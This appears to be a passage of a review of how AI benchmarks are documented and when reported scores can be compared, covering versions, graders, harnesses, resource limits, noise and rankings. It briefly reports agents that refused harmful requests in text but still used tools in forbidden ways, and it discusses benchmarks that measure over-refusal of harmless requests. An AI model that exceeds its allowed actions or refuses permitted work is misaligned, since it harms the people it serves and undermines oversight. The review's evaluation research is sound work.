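NeurIPS required a Croissant file for new datasets in its 2025 datasets and benchmarks track, which may spread the format more than voluntary adoption would. Such files should become much more common than they were in Reuel and colleagues' assessment, although the rule does not cover benchmarks that appear only as preprints or company announcements.

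### Whether completed forms are accurate

A program can check that a form is complete, but it usually can't verify that the entries are true. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's checking script would accept an absurd temperature of 999 because it is a number. The checks in *Every Eval Ever* cover required fields, data types and permitted values, and warn about possible duplicates, but they would not detect a wrong date that looked plausible.

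Even careful people make mistakes in such forms. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's paper gives all eight agent benchmarks an identity score of 0.5 in the text, but gives AgentBench a 1 in the table. Language models can fill in forms faster, as they did for *InclusionMed*, but their error rate in that case is unknown.

A form can also become inaccurate after its authors complete it. If they delete ten questions from the timetable benchmark and forget to update the metadata, the form will still list 200. A program could prevent this mistake by counting the questions in the file, but it could not explain why the authors deleted them.

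Accurate metadata can still omit an important difference between runs. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a collection of benchmarks with its own harness, and compared individual answers with the official records. In a test of matching product listings, the official run and the new one followed the same procedure but used different examples, because the order of rows in the data-processing software had changed.

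In another test, the official records for the model Pythia contained empty answers, all of which scored zero. The new run produced real answers and a low but non-zero score. The researchers found the empty answers because the records included each answer, which a summary listing only the model, benchmark and final score would not have done. Without details of how the model was originally run, however, such records can't always show the cause of a difference.

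### Costs to authors and benefits to users

Some parts of a benchmark's documentation take much longer to write than others. An author can record a version number, an item count and a licence in a few minutes. A datasheet takes longer because somebody has to remember and explain decisions made months earlier. A breakdown of failures may require reading hundreds of failed attempts.

Details of a run should be the easiest to record, because the harness already has most of them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines each that make two open-source agent programs save a manifest after every run. They describe these additions as examples, not finished software. Once a team has something similar in place, each further record takes almost no effort.

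The team that ran the test also benefits, since it may need to work out months later which settings produced a result. Authors have more reason to fill in a form that is useful to them than one that only helps others.

Good documentation can save other researchers much more work and money. Röttger and colleagues recorded about 3,300 facts for their catalogue, and Solanke then covered many of the same benchmarks. With reliable metadata, a program could have collected some of those facts for both projects. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the more expensive agent tests.

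Cost data can also change which system a user chooses. On CocoaBench, a test of general digital assistants, the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds reached the same accuracy with GPT-5.4, but Codex was cheaper and faster on average.

These benefits depend on people using the information, and most benchmarks probably have few users. Requiring every author to complete a datasheet, a Croissant file and a benchmark card would waste a lot of time, especially if all three required the same facts. A short set of fields for the version, item count, source, language, licence, grader and a link to known faults would meet most users' basic needs. Benchmarks that regulators or hospitals rely on deserve fuller documentation.

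Leaderboards may be in the best position to change what people record about individual runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that a leaderboard accept a manifest with each score and show which fields the submitter has completed. A single benchmark's maintainers could do this without waiting for the field to agree on a standard, and developers who want a place on the leaderboard would have a reason to supply the information.

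## When two reported scores can be compared

A reader can compare scores from two studies directly if both used the same questions, marked the answers in the same way and ran the models under the same conditions, and if the difference is larger than chance would produce. Published scores often don't meet these conditions, even when they come from one company. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model, from seven AI companies. Only a third of the agent results in a card used the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and harness as the results for the company's previous leading model.

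### Seven conditions

| Condition | Gap in upkeep or documentation that leaves it unknown |
|---|---|
| Same items and version | The authors changed the files without a new version number, or the paper gives no item count |
| Same grader | The documentation names no grader version, or somebody repaired old code without saying so |
| Same metric | The paper gives a familiar name but no formula |
| Same harness | The record of the run omits the harness or its version |
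| Same resource limits | The benchmark's documentation sets no limits on time and memory, or does not explain how to enforce them |
| Clearly identified models | The record omits the exact model, its settings or the date |
| Difference larger than chance | The paper omits the number of items or attempts |

Two scores can cover different items even if the benchmark's name and version match. For example, OpenAI has run SWE-bench Verified on only 477 of its 500 tasks, which Epoch AI attributes to infrastructure problems. That omission is public, but some papers don't mention that they used a subset. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call this "silent subsetting" and think the usual motive is cost, since a full run of a large agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model.

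A version number is more useful if it also tells readers what to do with old scores. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench adopted such a system with version 4.0:

- **From 4.0.0 to 5.0.0:** the tasks, instructions or resource limits have changed, so old scores need a fresh run.
- **From 4.0.0 to 4.1.0:** only the grader has changed, so it is enough to regrade the old outputs.
- **From 4.0.0 to 4.0.1:** the change should not affect scores, so the old ones remain valid.

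Under these rules, Terminal-Bench 2.1 would have been version 3.0, because its repairs changed some instructions and time limits. Regrading also requires saved outputs.

Changing the grader can raise or lower every score. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a method for building agent benchmarks, used GPT-5.5 as the grader and then repeated the grading with a model from another family. The second grader ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher.

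Using a different grader can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) regraded stored outputs from several benchmarks without running the models again. For τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools, they compared a grader that checks the final state of a database with graders that check which tools the agent called. The choice of grader changed scores by as much as 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

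Simpler tests were much less sensitive to how answers were extracted and checked. Scores changed by only 0.6 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and by 1.0 point on GPQA. Exceptions include the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, which are almost 15 points apart.

**Model.** Developers can change the model behind a name without announcing it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that two papers written six months apart could both report results for "gpt-4o" but have tested different models. A name also leaves out settings such as reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In their Terminal-Bench tests, Buchanan and colleagues set this to "xhigh" for OpenAI's GPT models and "high" for Anthropic's Claude models. They published both settings, but many reports leave them out.

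### Metric collision

When two benchmarks use the same metric name for different quantities, the mismatch is harder to notice than a missing version number, because nothing appears to be missing.

Solanke gives "safety score" as an example. The safe score in the NESSiE benchmark measures whether a model withholds information it has been told not to reveal. CASTLE's safety score is an equally weighted measure of personalised safety, or how safe answers are for a particular user. MedSafetyBench has a weighted score for medical safety. A model could withhold all the information it should in NESSiE and still give dangerous medical advice, so readers can't infer from a 90% on one of these tests how a model would score on the other two.

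A high "refusal rate" can be good or bad, depending on the benchmark. Some benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, so higher is better, but OR-Bench measures how often it refuses harmless ones, so lower is better. A model that refused everything would score 100% on both. Solanke also lists a "wise refusal rate", which credits a model for declining to answer when it is uncertain, and a "compliance rate" from MedSafetyBench. The latter concerns compliance with professional ethics, whereas in many other safety tests "compliance" means doing what a harmful request asks.

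| Name | What it can mean, according to Solanke |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct facts, of rules followed, or of prompts put in the right moderation category |
| Attack success rate | Share of all attacks that worked, or a count that treats attacks with the same strategy as one |
| Composite score | An average with equal weights, or one that gives some subjects or harder tasks more weight |

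One remedy is to combine two measures that a model could otherwise satisfy separately. NESSiE pairs each task where the model should withhold information with one where the model should provide it, and its "Safe–Helpful" metric requires success on both. A model that always refused would get a perfect safe score but a Safe–Helpful score of zero.

Whether a model is graded as safe can depend on whether the grader checks only its text or also its actions. Masters and colleagues reanalysed 4,855 responses that a benchmark called GAP had classed as safe because the agent refused or avoided the harmful request in its text. In 1,002 of them (21%), the agent had used a tool in a forbidden way. Almost all of these responses contained an explicit refusal.

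Scores on tests of ability can also share a name but use different criteria for success. MLE-bench tests agents on data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. When Masters and colleagues scored one set of archived entries in two ways, the pass rate was 34.2% if an entry had to beat the median competitor and 13.3% if it had to earn a gold medal.

Studies also commonly differ in how they treat runs that produce no answer. Two agents based on GPT-4o, SWE-agent and Agentless, were 15.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified when missing answers counted as failures. The gap fell to 13.3 points when Masters and colleagues excluded the missing answers, because SWE-agent had submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 tasks and Agentless for only 4. Readers can seldom make this correction themselves. Masters and colleagues checked 50 popular repositories of training and evaluation software, and none reported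 the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score.

Nobody seems to know how common metric collisions are. Solanke groups examples into families but does not count them, and acknowledges that a systematic count across the catalogue would strengthen the argument. Masters and colleagues chose benchmarks that people already score in at least two ways, so the largest gaps they found are not typical.

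### Harnesses and time limits

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues compared OpenAI's Codex harness with the benchmark's standard harness, Terminus-2. With the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long for each task, most of the gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

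Most of Codex's advantage therefore came from speed. With Terminus-2, the models could solve many of the same tasks but ran out of time. Across the study, more than half of all failed attempts under the normal limits ended in a time-out. The share ranged from 18% of failures in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

A short time limit can be reasonable, since many users care how long they wait. But a score under a short limit measures speed as well as ability, and a reader who doesn't know the limit can't tell how much each contributed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never use up.

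Other studies report harness effects of different sizes. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran models in several harnesses on 274 general tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen.

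*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) provides the best evidence that harnesses matter little. It tested three models in three harnesses on a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro. Across 642 tasks, the task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

These percentages make the harness effect look smaller than it is, because individual attempts vary so much. If about half of all attempts succeed, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a typical difference of 2 or 3 points between harnesses, and 2.7% to about 8 points between models. The harness mattered less than the model, but 3 points is enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores. One model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

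The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page suggests that a harness's effect on scores varies by model, so readers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% in Terminus-2 and 65.8% in Gemini CLI, a difference of 8.1 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.6% and 65.8% in the same two harnesses.

The harness can determine which model appears better. In the Terminus-2 harness, Gemini 3 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. When each model ran in its own developer's harness, Claude was 3.1 points ahead, although that lead is within the published margins of error.

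Whether the harnesses need to match depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two finished products wants to know how each model performs in the harness that comes with it. Showing that one model is more capable than another requires testing both in the same harness, and preferably in more than one, in case the first suits one model better.

### Memory and other infrastructure

Anthropic began studying infrastructure because its own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's computing provider let tasks exceed it briefly. Both had followed the recommendation, which does not specify how strictly to enforce the limits.

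The table shows three of the six resource settings that the company then tested on one Claude model:

| Limit | Attempts with infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within the noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than errors fell because the agents could use approaches that need a lot of memory, which made the test easier.

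The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's tasks ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory.

Anthropic recommends scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points on an agent benchmark unless the set-ups are documented and matched. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but differences in set-up can also produce larger leads. In Anthropic's own experiment, scores under the most extreme settings differed by 6 points. Anthropic found this effect in several of its models, though the size varied, and it has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

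Some influences on scores are even harder to document. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the service that runs the model is slower when busy. They did not measure this, but they suggest running public tests at several times and on several days.

### Differences due to chance

An agent can get a different score each time it runs, even if nothing in the set-up changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the least random setting. They conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

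### A worked comparison: 72% and 66%

Suppose one paper reports that model A solved 72% of the tasks in an 89-task benchmark, and another reports that model B solved 66% of them. Each model attempted each task once. Neither paper names the version of the benchmark or describes the harness.

The standard error of a score is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks:

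- Model A: √(0.72 × 0.28 / 89) = 0.048, or 4.8 points
- Model B: √(0.66 × 0.34 / 89) = 0.050, or 5.0 points

If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.8² + 5.0²), or about 6.9 points, which is larger than the 6-point gap. Two equally good models would score at least 6 points apart nearly 40% of the time.

This calculation accounts only for chance, because its only inputs are the score and the number of tasks. It assumes that both scores come from the same test under the same conditions. With 10,000 tasks instead of 89, each standard error would fall to about half a point, but any effect of a different version or harness would remain.

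Several undisclosed differences could each account for most or all of the gap:

| Possible difference between the papers | Size of the effect elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Another run of the same agent | 2.2 to 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) |
| Looser limits on memory and processors | Up to 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Anthropic) |
| Repaired version of the benchmark | About 4 points on average on Terminal-Bench, and up to 12 (Buchanan and colleagues) |
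| Different harness | 0.2 and 8.1 points for two Gemini models (Snorkel AI) |
| Different grader | About 11.5 points (*Benchmark Factory*) |

The direction of the error is also unknown. If only the first paper used a repaired version that adds 4 points, model A's real lead is about 2 points. If only the second paper used it, the lead is about 10 points. Widening the margin of error on each score does not solve this problem, because nobody knows how likely each possibility is.

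The two papers support the conclusion that both models, in whatever harness each used, can solve well over half of the tasks in some version of this benchmark. They do not show which model is better. If model B had scored 30%, the 42-point gap would be much larger than any effect in the table, and it would be reasonable to conclude that the first paper's agent was better, though part of its advantage might come from the harness rather than the model.

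Retesting both models with the same benchmark version, grader, harness, and time and memory limits would remove most of these uncertainties. The tester could also compare the models task by task, which is more precise than comparing totals because both are tested on the same easy and hard tasks.

One attempt at each task would still not be enough to show that model A is better than model B. If model A scored 72% and model B scored 66%, they solved 64 and 59 tasks. The evidence for model A would be strongest if it solved every task that model B solved and five more. If the models were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same model 6.25% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), which is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In practice, model B would probably solve a few tasks that model A did not, and the evidence would be weaker.

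Running each task five times would reduce the noise between runs by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of 5). This need not be expensive. Dong and colleagues spent about $115 running four models on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, three times each. At the same average price per attempt, running two models five times on 89 tasks would cost roughly $650, although some tasks and models cost much more than others.

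The rerun would show only which model does better on these 89 tasks, in this harness and with these limits. Buchanan and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat it with a longer time limit, to see whether the leading model is more capable or just faster.

If the two papers had published their models' full outputs, someone could regrade those outputs with one grader and one metric without running either model. Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish such records as standard practice. Regrading would not correct for a different harness or time limit, because those affect what the model does.

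### Do rankings survive?

A common reply is that exact scores don't matter much as long as the ranking is right. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes this case in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calling model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Hardt argues that absolute scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings do "to a surprising degree".

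The best evidence comes from image recognition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* reports that models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on a new set of ImageNet test images built in 2019, but their order barely changed. Hardt describes a more demanding test using ImageNot, a dataset that researchers designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

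Some newer results fit this pattern. Rankings stayed very similar after the repairs to Terminal-Bench, and *Benchmark Factory*'s two graders ranked the agents in the same order despite the 11.5-point difference. Changes that affect all models about equally don't change the ranking. The harness results are different because one harness can help some models much more than others.

Hardt does not think the stability of the ImageNet era extends to today's language models. Researchers trained the ImageNet models on the same data, whereas language models learn from huge collections of text that outsiders cannot inspect. A weaker model may rank higher because it was trained on more material like the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, which is difficult for outsiders if a developer doesn't allow it.

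Hardt also warns about benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, because adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks and ranks models by their average position. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A's average position is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Two weak models then join, finishing last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average position is now 2.0, while B's is still 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. A benchmark that averages scores instead of positions doesn't have this problem.

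A ranking can be stable overall but unreliable for models ranked next to each other, which are often the ones people most want to compare. On 1 September 2026, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of each other. Dong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of them. Their test could reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more, and the largest gap between adjacent agents was 1.4 points.

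Faulty graders add to the uncertainty. When Dong and colleagues applied stricter tests to the top 30 agents, the typical agent lost 17.7% of its passing solutions. The stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of agents that were adjacent in the ranking and whose scores had differed. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so their original order was mostly noise.

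Two agents with tied scores aren't necessarily equally good, because a pass mark can hide differences that a finer metric reveals. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests. Its top ten models are indistinguishable if each result counts only as a pass or a fail against the median human contestant, but the full contest scores separate the same results into three groups.

Rankings don't help when a decision depends on the score itself. A company might require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous capabilities. A model that scores 45% with one grader might score 56.5% with another, if the new grader had the same effect as the one in *Benchmark Factory*. The model would then need the safeguards even though its behaviour hadn't changed. *Benchmark Factory* therefore recommends fixing the grader as part of the benchmark and setting thresholds again whenever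 the grader changes.

This problem could affect OpenAI's release and safety decisions, because the company uses measurements of its models' capabilities in making them. These include decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

A ranking shows that a new model is better than an old one, but not by how much. A graph of scores over time can show progress that never happened if the benchmark changed between tests. For example, if a developer tests the same agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in March and on 2.1 in June, its score will probably rise by several points.

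Even when the test stays the same, the slope of such a graph can be hard to interpret because it depends on which tasks the test happens to include. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that speed-ups and turning points mean little unless scores have natural units. The author admits having no real background in statistics and not checking the post carefully, but the basic point is sound. A rise from 40% to 50% could mean that a model learned one trick that solves a tenth of the tasks, while a rise from 90% to 95% could require several new abilities.

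Benchmark maintainers can link the scores from one version to those from the next. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half, and reran three reference agents to link the two scales. This was almost as accurate as rerunning every old model, with a difference of 1 to 3 points. That is accurate enough to show a large improvement over several years, but not to rank two models that are 2 points apart.
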